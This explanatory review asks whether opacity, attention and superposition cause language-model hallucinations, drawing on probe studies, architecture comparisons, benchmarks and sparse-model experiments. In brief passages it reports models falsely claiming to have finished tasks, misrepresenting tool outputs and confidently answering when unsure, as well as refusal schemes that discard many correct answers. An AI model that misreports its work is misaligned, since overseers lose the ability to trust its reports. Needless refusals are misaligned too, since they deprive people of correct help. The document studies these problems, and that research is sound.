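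Opacity doesn't explain these errors well. The relevant information was readable, at least to a simple classifier, but the model still gave the wrong answer. The remedy would be to train the model to act on the signal, or to have another program act on it. The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example of the first approach. It seems to result from training the model as a chat assistant, and Lindsey and colleagues say its purpose is to prevent hallucination.

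These findings don't establish that the model "knew" it was wrong, for two reasons. First, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they infer from such findings. Second, a probe is trained on thousands of answers that people or programs have marked as right or wrong, so it may combine clues, such as a rare name and an unusually exact date, that the model itself never combines.

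The other reason comes from Obeso and colleagues, who used probes in one model to check text written by another. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked its own model's text. Much of the signal must therefore come from the text itself, as read by any capable model, rather than from information inside the original model about how it produced the answer.

Interventions provide stronger evidence because they change the output. They show that the answer depends on a feature or head for the prompts tested, but not how often the same mechanism operates on other prompts. Adding a vector twice as long as the one it modifies may also push the model into a state that never occurs without intervention. The Karpathy case is the most informative because the researchers found the same features active in an error that the model made without intervention.

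Acting on a signal can also block correct answers. Obeso and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, accuracy on the attempted questions rose, but achieving a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

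### Errors that look like knowledge

Some errors leave much weaker signals. Orgad and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how the model answered them over 30 attempts, then trained probes to recognise each type from a single answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models.

| Behaviour over 30 attempts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gives many different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Usually gives the right answer | 0.81–0.88 |
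| Gives a right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Usually gives the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |

The probes easily detected when the model was guessing. They did worst on questions it consistently got wrong, and these confident errors are the ones that mislead people most. Semantic entropy would also tend to miss these errors, because the model's answers hardly vary.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. Hallucinations without such associations involve a different internal process from ordinary recall, and detectors can pick them up. Those that draw on associations involve nearly the same steps as recalling a fact, and detectors scored only about 0.48 to 0.69 on them in the Llama model tested. The lower end is no better than guessing. The paper concludes that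 internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

The false answer about Karpathy seems to be of the associated kind. Karpathy is a real deep learning researcher and the paper is a real deep learning paper, so only the link between them is false. Obeso and colleagues say their method is weak on such errors because no single name in the sentence is invented. Their probes also did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest this may be because the larger models' text contains true facts that the model doing the checking never learned, so these facts look invented.

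A failed detector does not prove that there is no signal, because a better probe might find one. If one does, opacity was part of the problem, since it kept people from catching the errors. But if a model learned a false association in the same way as it learns true ones, its internals may contain nothing that reveals the error, and even someone who could read all of them would see ordinary recall. Finding the error would then require checking the answer against outside sources, as Obeso and colleagues did when they used web searches to label their training data.

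## Error rates across architectures and model generations

If attention caused most hallucinations, language models without it should hallucinate less, and models that keep it should improve little from one generation to the next. Researchers have data on both points, but few comparisons isolate the effect of architecture, because models with different architectures usually also differ in size and training data.

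### Twenty tests of hallucination

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing attention-only, recurrent and hybrid models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their 20 tasks fall into six groups: answering questions from memory, summarising, reading comprehension, following instructions, detecting hallucinations and checking facts. Some tasks test for disagreement with a given text (closed-domain errors), and others for false claims about the world (open-domain errors). Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

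Neither kind of architecture performed better overall. The recurrent FalconMamba averaged 41.2 against 35.9 for Falcon, an attention model of the same size, but the hybrid Jamba averaged 42.7 against 50.4 for the attention model Mixtral.

Two tasks produced much larger gaps. PopQA contains questions about little-known people and things, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one. In MemoTrap, a model must give a proverb an unusual ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early" instead of "never". Each MemoTrap item compares two endings, so guessing would score about 50. In the table, the first model in each pair is recurrent or hybrid and the second uses only attention.

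| Pair | PopQA, first | PopQA, second | MemoTrap, first | MemoTrap, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba 7B, Falcon 7B | 0.7 | 17.5 | 58.8 | 38.9 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B, Gemma 2 9B | 16.0 | 21.3 | 42.4 | 34.4 |
| Jamba, Mixtral | 0.4 | 31.9 | 69.3 | 36.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B, Pythia 2.8B | 11.9 | 6.0 | 47.3 | 51.0 |

Based on the first three pairs, Huang and colleagues suggest that attention models rely more on memorised facts, while recurrent models rely more on the input text. If so, recurrent models would be worse at recalling rare facts and better at following unusual instructions.

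The last pair, Mamba and Pythia, shows the opposite pattern on both tests and is the best matched of the four. Both models were trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, whereas FalconMamba was trained on several times as much text as Falcon. Huang and colleagues think the differences seen in the other pairs may appear only in models trained on more than a trillion tokens. Differences in training data are another possible explanation.

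The near-zero PopQA scores are also suspicious because FalconMamba beat Falcon by 64.1 to 58.7 on TriviaQA, a test of more ordinary general knowledge, so it did not lack facts in general. A correct answer can fail an exact-match test if it is worded unexpectedly. The recurrent model Finch may have had a similar problem in the same study. It scored 11.8 on summarisation with 1.6 billion parameters and 0.03 with 3 billion, which looks more like unusable output than a sudden rise in hallucination.

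MemoTrap scores also vary greatly within the same architecture. Pythia's score fell from 72.4 at 160 million parameters to 42.4 at 12 billion, presumably because larger models have memorized the proverbs better. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, raised Falcon's score from 38.9 to 60.8 and lowered FalconMamba's from 58.8 to 56.2, putting Falcon, the attention model, ahead.

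### Replacing attention in one model

To control for training data, Huang and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in Llama 3 8B with Mamba layers. In other versions, made for comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to their untrained state. They then trained the replaced or reset layers on the same text and gave all versions the same instruction tuning. The table shows average scores on tasks about a given text and on tasks about world facts.

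| New layers | Given text, before tuning | After | World facts, before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% attention | 31.4 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| 25% Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| 50% attention | 30.3 | 34.8 | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| 50% Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the versions with Mamba layers scored about four points higher on sticking to a given text. Tuning removed this gap by improving the attention versions by about as much while hardly affecting the others. On world facts, the two groups never differed by more than 1.5 points. Averages can hide differences on single tasks such as PopQA, but there is no sign in them that attention makes a model much more prone to hallucination.

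The early advantage of the Mamba versions may not come from recurrence either. Huang and colleagues adapted a recipe by Wang and colleagues that copies the old attention weights into the new Mamba layers. If Huang and colleagues kept that step, the Mamba layers started with learned information that the reset attention layers had lost. All the modified versions also scored below the original Llama 3, which scored 37.6 on given texts and 48.1 on world facts before tuning, so the modifications themselves did some damage.

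Instruction tuning generally makes attention models more faithful to a text but does little for recurrent ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models may already follow the text well, or may need a different kind of training.

### Which words favour which architecture

Training two complete models in nearly the same way gives a fairer comparison than surgery on a finished one. In June 2026, Li and Merrill compared Olmo 3, a Transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid model of the same size. The two have closely matched training data, tokenizers and training recipes. Li and Merrill gave both models the same texts and recorded the probability each one gave to every actual next token. The gap for a token is

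Δ = ln p(hybrid) − ln p(Transformer),

so a positive value favours the hybrid. On content words such as nouns and verbs, the average gap was 0.038. Since e to the power of 0.038 is about 1.039, the hybrid typically gave the right word a probability 3.9% higher than the Transformer did, for example 20.8% instead of 20%.

| Type of prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Content words | Hybrid better by 0.038 |
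| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | Hybrid better by 0.024 |
| Opening and closing brackets in ordinary text | Hybrid's lead larger on opening brackets |
| Next word of a long phrase that appeared earlier | Almost no difference |
| Which of two people or things has a given property | Hybrid better |
| Closing bracket or tag in constructed texts | Transformer better |

The difference between content and function words remained after Li and Merrill controlled for token frequency, difficulty and repetition. They hypothesize that the recurrent layers help keep track of what a document is about, which matters more for choosing a noun than for choosing "of". This is consistent with the proofs that some recurrent layers can track changing states that Transformers cannot.

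The property test is the closest to closed-domain hallucination. The model reads a short text that gives two entities different attributes, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and then has to identify which entity has one of the attributes. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the Transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances, meaning it tended to choose the wrong entity. But the Transformer did better than the hybrid at every distance when the task was to supply the bracket that matched an earlier opening one. A long gap between a piece of information and its use is therefore not enough to predict which architecture will do better.

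Li and Merrill also compared three billion-parameter models trained on the same data: a Transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model. Late in training, the Transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss, the usual measure of prediction error. The recurrent model was better at content words that did not complete a repeated phrase, but on five-token phrases repeated from earlier in the text, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the other two. This means it gave the right token 10 to 18% less probability than they did.

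These differences are real but small, and better next-word prediction does not guarantee fewer false statements. Removing attention to avoid hallucinations might improve a model's tracking of who owns what but worsen its copying of names and numbers.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Error rates often differ more between generations of the same company's models than between matched architectures. Understanding what changed requires counting wrong answers and refusals separately, because a model that gets half of its questions right may have answered the other half wrongly or admitted that it did not know.

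*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that keeps the two apart. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and asks specialised questions about fields such as law, health and software, which models have to answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate,

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not answered),

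which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct. A rate of 88% therefore does not mean that 88% of all answers were wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
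| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for the other models come from Artificial Analysis. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate, so rounding makes the Gemini rows approximate.

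Accuracy hardly changed between the two Gemini models, but wrong answers fell by almost half because the newer model declined to answer more often. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, attempted 93.4% of the questions and gave more right and more wrong answers than Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its net score stayed level, but its hallucination rate rose.

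Other recent Claude models show the same tradeoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. In its own tests, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more cautious on a set of difficult questions in 12 languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that it tended to express uncertainty and had the lowest share of wrong answers, 12.1%.

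In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the new set correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies about 12% wrong and 9% unanswered or partly right. Because the new set is harder, the rise from Fable 5.1's 67.2% correct probably understates the improvement. This time, wrong answers seem to have fallen because the model could answer more questions correctly.

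The lowest hallucination rates on the new set were about 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate can therefore reflect caution more than knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. A model can less easily raise its accuracy by being cautious. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy rises strongly with size among models with public weights.

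### How far the measurements can be trusted

Test conditions can matter as much as a new model generation. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, or 57 on the scale used here. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 about 43 on the full set. The public questions do not seem to be much easier, because 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private parts of the October version. Fable's safeguards, which can pass a question to another model, may explain some of the difference.

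Even repeated tests by the same company can give different results. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June 2026, and its September figures work out to 43. A lead of two or three points on this benchmark therefore means little.

Companies' own tests can be harder to assess. OpenAI used an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the published description had "barely any details" and omitted the number of questions (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

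AA-Omniscience also covers only open-domain errors. Anthropic tested for closed-domain errors by having other AI models put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated situations and score its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs or earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models, and it falsely claimed to have finished a task less often. Yet it gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5. The rates of the two kinds of hallucination can evidently move in opposite directions from one model to the next, which is hard to explain by a single cause such as attention.

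### Changing the numbers in a sum

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested for brittle reasoning by turning 100 school mathematics problems into templates and changing the names and numbers to make 50 versions of the set. Models' scores varied from version to version, although the reasoning required was the same.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems of this kind, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 17.5 points lower than on the original test, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini 65.7 points lower. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating patterns of reasoning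 from their training data.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov questioned the first result in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). With n questions and a true accuracy of p, chance alone gives scores a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 3 points for 100 questions and an accuracy of 90%. Scores of 87 and 93 on different versions are therefore nothing unusual. They argued that for most of the models, the drop after changing the numbers was too small to distinguish from chance, and that the templates tended to produce larger numbers than the original problems. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Neither objection explains the far larger drops caused by irrelevant remarks.

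### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more, and giving them the correct algorithm barely helped.

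A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so rare mistakes add up, as they do over many reads in the flip-flop task. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks in 97% of attempts and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in 36%. It would practically never complete the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability, but it would not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

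In a reply to the Apple study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits. When he asked models to write a short program that prints the moves, rather than list the moves themselves, they did well on a puzzle with fifteen disks. He also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models had failed were impossible to solve.

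In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) then repeated two of the tests. Once they removed the impossible cases, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time. So the output limit was only part of the problem for 2025 models.

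### Harder problems in 2026

Current models solve mathematics problems much harder than these puzzles. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists a Mythos 5 score of 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. On RiemannBench, which covers research topics, the score rose from 34% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 43% for Mythos Preview and 55% for Mythos 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% and Opus 5 73.2%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by Vellum. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which may have helped Astra but not the Claude models.

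These results are evidence against the claim that language models can only match patterns from school problems. They are less informative about brittleness, because a model can solve very hard problems and still get an easy one wrong because it contains an irrelevant remark. Measuring brittleness requires comparing results on several versions of the same problem, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. The capability tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card include neither GSM-Symbolic nor the Apple puzzles.

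ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because it puts models in unfamiliar environments whose rules they have to discover. Vellum reproduces scores of 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. However, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisers as reporting that Astra scored 63% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99% with another. Part of Astra's lead may therefore come from the harness, and failing such a test does not by itself show that a model cannot reason.

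### What can change while attention stays

If attention alone made a certain share of answers wrong, that share could not fall in models that still use attention. The best evidence comes from cases where the architecture certainly stayed the same. Instruction tuning raised Falcon's MemoTrap score by 22 points, more than the gap between Falcon and its recurrent counterpart. A different harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points without any change to the model. Training, tools and test conditions can each change scores by more than the differences between architectures that Huang and colleagues or Li and Merrill found when they matched the training.

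Comparisons between generations are weaker evidence, because leading companies do not publish full architectures. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes the model's training data in general terms and does not specify how the network is built. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, apparently because it was trained to decline more often, but outsiders cannot rule out a change in its layers. The unconfirmed reports of looping in GPT-6 Astra concern such a change.

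Falling error rates also don't show that attention is harmless. Attention could still contribute to the remaining errors, especially in cases like the entity-tracking test, where a closely matched hybrid did better. A model trained to say "I don't know" may also make fewer errors only because it declines to answer more often, while its retrieval is as faulty as before.

The figures are even less informative about opacity. To compare opacity with error rates over time, researchers would need a consistent measure of how well people can understand each generation of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track progress in explainability does not exist.

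## Experiments that make the internals easier to read

If hard-to-read internals cause errors, making a model easier to read should reduce its errors. Checking whether it does tests the idea more directly than comparing architectures. Researchers have tried reducing the overlap between a network's features, and have trained Transformers with few connections or few active parts.

### How features come to overlap

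In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list. They call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

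Their network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x lists how strongly each feature is present, each column of W is one feature's direction, h is the compressed vector and b is a list of offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose a network represents three features of a text as directions in two dimensions: blue (1, 0), praise (0, 1) and law (0.6, 0.8). The overlap between two features, measured by the dot product, is 0.6 for blue and law, 0.8 for praise and law, and 0 for blue and praise. With an offset of −0.8 for each feature, the readings are as follows.

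| Present in the text | h | Blue | Praise | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Law | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blue and praise | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The offset hides the interference while only one feature is present. When blue and praise occur together, their interference adds up to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and law gets the highest reading although the text has nothing to do with law.

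The arrangement of the directions matters too. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, every overlap is −0.5 and the network needs no offset. Blue and praise together then give readings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the absent feature does not appear, but the two present features are read at half their strength.

Superposition causes little interference when features rarely occur together. When features were always present, the toy networks kept only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this generalises to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis.

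### Attacks that exploit the overlap

An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network give a wrong answer. The 2022 study reported preliminary evidence that superposition makes such attacks possible. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how. An attacker can change a target feature's reading by slightly activating many features that overlap with it. The total change is

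Σ δᵢεᵢ,

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and εᵢ is its overlap with the target. If 400 features each have an overlap of 0.1, raising each by 0.025 adds 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as if the target itself were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were present. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, but they argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

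In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled how much features overlapped by changing the network's size instead. Each input contained evidence for several classes. The network had to squeeze the input through a narrow layer and then name the class with the most evidence. They could recalculate the right answer after every change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

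When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept its width fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. The mathematically best attack for turning class j into class k is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W_e is the table that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the two classes' directions. Attacks found by a standard search method pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. In another test, the researchers kept one class at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs alone. Together, these results are strong evidence that overlap can itself cause errors, at least in small networks under attack.

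The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision Transformers, which classify images, and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the two involved. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This shows that attacks exploit overlap when there is a lot of it, but it doesn't show how many attacks would fail without it. The narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 59%, although a different type of network showed the same trend in overlap with a smaller loss of accuracy. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

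### Does training against attacks reduce overlap?

Adversarial training can make a network more robust by including attacked inputs in the training data. If overlap is the main weakness, this training should reduce it. It did in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, where ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as robust ones. Gorton and Lewis could not directly measure or change superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal vectors of its robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition.

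But adversarial training may reduce overlap only as a by-product of removing weak features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, even at the two levels where ordinary training kept all 100. The weak features had values of at most 0.2, while the strong ones reached 6, so an attack scaled to the whole input could easily overwhelm a weak one. This could have led the network to drop the weak features even if nothing overlapped, though Elimadi thinks their interference also contributed.

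Adversarial training can even increase superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features in a layer,

F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activity. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them has 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

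Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features in networks that sorted images into two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in networks that sorted them into ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Robustness and superposition can therefore increase together, contrary to the simple prediction that robust networks must have less superposition.

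This doesn't refute the experiments that varied overlap directly. F estimates how many features a layer holds, not how harmful their arrangement is, and it depends on how well the autoencoders work. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that overlap can also be useful, because interference can be constructive when features tend to occur together. If "snow" partly activates "cold", the extra activity will usually be right.

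### Does overlap cause hallucination?

The experiments on robustness used deliberate attacks on toy networks and image classifiers, so they did not measure false statements by language models. Stevinson and colleagues note that few features are active on natural inputs, which keeps interference manageable, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur naturally. Overlap is therefore a more plausible cause of errors on strange prompts than of an invented birthday in answer to an ordinary question.

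These experiments don't establish whether interference from unrelated features caused Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Karpathy. Interference could have activated the model's known-answer features, but so could a learned association between a familiar name and having an answer, which is closer to the explanation Anthropic's researchers gave. To show that it was interference, they would have to remove the overlap between features without changing what the model had learned about the name, and see whether the false answer disappeared.

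*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) studies how to reduce interference between features in language models so that researchers can change one feature without disturbing others. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether interference contributes to hallucination, by comparing models that have different amounts of interference but the same training data and general ability. Until someone does this, the link between superposition and hallucination is only a hypothesis.

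### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a model to be readable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that OpenAI researchers trained this way on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

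They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss below a target. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

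Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
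| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit, then confirmed them in the model. Similarly capable ordinary models also made the error on long lists. This is some of the best evidence on whether opacity causes errors. The fault was an average that shrinks as the text grows. Making the model readable did not remove the fault, but it did let people predict when the model would fail. The researchers did not compare the overall error rates of sparse and ordinary models, and these models were too limited for a meaningful test of hallucination.

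Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues think models of this kind will probably never match the most capable ones. Reading a circuit also took a researcher about a day, and the team chose the three circuits it read because they looked simple.

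*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Fewer active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons rather than the number of connections. Its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, but only the eight most active at each token affect the output.

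In the readability test, a language model described what activates a neuron, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new texts would activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, same prediction loss | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 86.6% |

The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability as the next word. Korznikov and colleagues tried 15 more prompts, and 14 needed at most 50 neurons to reach this level, with a median of 12.

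The more readable model needed a wider network, with eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model that reached the same loss. Two models can therefore predict text equally well on average even though one is much easier to read. They could still make different kinds of mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two models' false statements or their answers to altered prompts. Korznikov and colleagues' tests of neurons and circuits don't make either comparison.

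### Sparse attention in trained models

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from existing language models, which makes their method more practical. They added a gate to every link between two positions, so that a head's output becomes

yᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector, and the gate gᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1. Unlike softmax, a closed gate removes a position completely. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss near a target.

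| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. An increase of 0.04 in loss means that the right token typically gets about 4% less probability. With this small increase in loss, the circuits became much simpler. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the correct letter in a copying task took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

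The sparse version of OLMo also kept most of the original's performance on general benchmarks. If the extra links had been causing many of the original's errors, removing more than 99% of those links should have raised its scores. This is only weak evidence about hallucination, because general benchmarks may miss changes in how often a model contradicts a document or invents a fact. By contrast, concentrating attention through sharpening did reduce errors on the one-bit memory task.

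### Clear attention over mixed vectors

Sparse attention does not necessarily make it easier to see which words mattered. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this on recurrent and Transformer text classifiers by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can set a weight to exactly zero. In the "Mary hurt herself" example, sparsemax would raise the weight on "Mary" from 0.665 to 1 and lower the weights on the other two words to 0.

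An attention weight of 1 shows which vector a head used, but not which words supplied the information in that vector. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influenced each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (only one word matters) to 1 (all matter equally). In the Transformer that classified film reviews, the score was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Across the other datasets and the recurrent model, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so even with sparse attention the vectors mixed information from many words.

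They also found that as they made attention sparser on the film reviews, the weights agreed less with other measures of which words mattered, possibly because the model responded by spreading information differently among its internal vectors. The experiments tested how well attention works as an explanation, not whether sparse attention makes a classifier more robust.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) reported a more favourable result on image tasks where the researchers knew which patch contained the answer. Sparsemax identified the correct patch over 10% more often than softmax, while penalising spread-out attention brought no improvement. Each attention weight had a clear meaning in these tasks because it applied to a separate patch of the image. Forcing the model to use a single patch also made its choice easier to identify, but reduced accuracy.

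Draye and colleagues' results are compatible with Meister and colleagues'. Closing most of the links leaves researchers fewer routes to trace through the model, but they still have to trace the information at each position back to the words it came from.

### Repairing a diagnosed fault

Even if opacity does not cause errors, understanding a model might help people fix them. To test this convincingly, researchers would change a mechanism they had identified as the cause of the errors, measure errors on tasks they had not used to find it, and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning.

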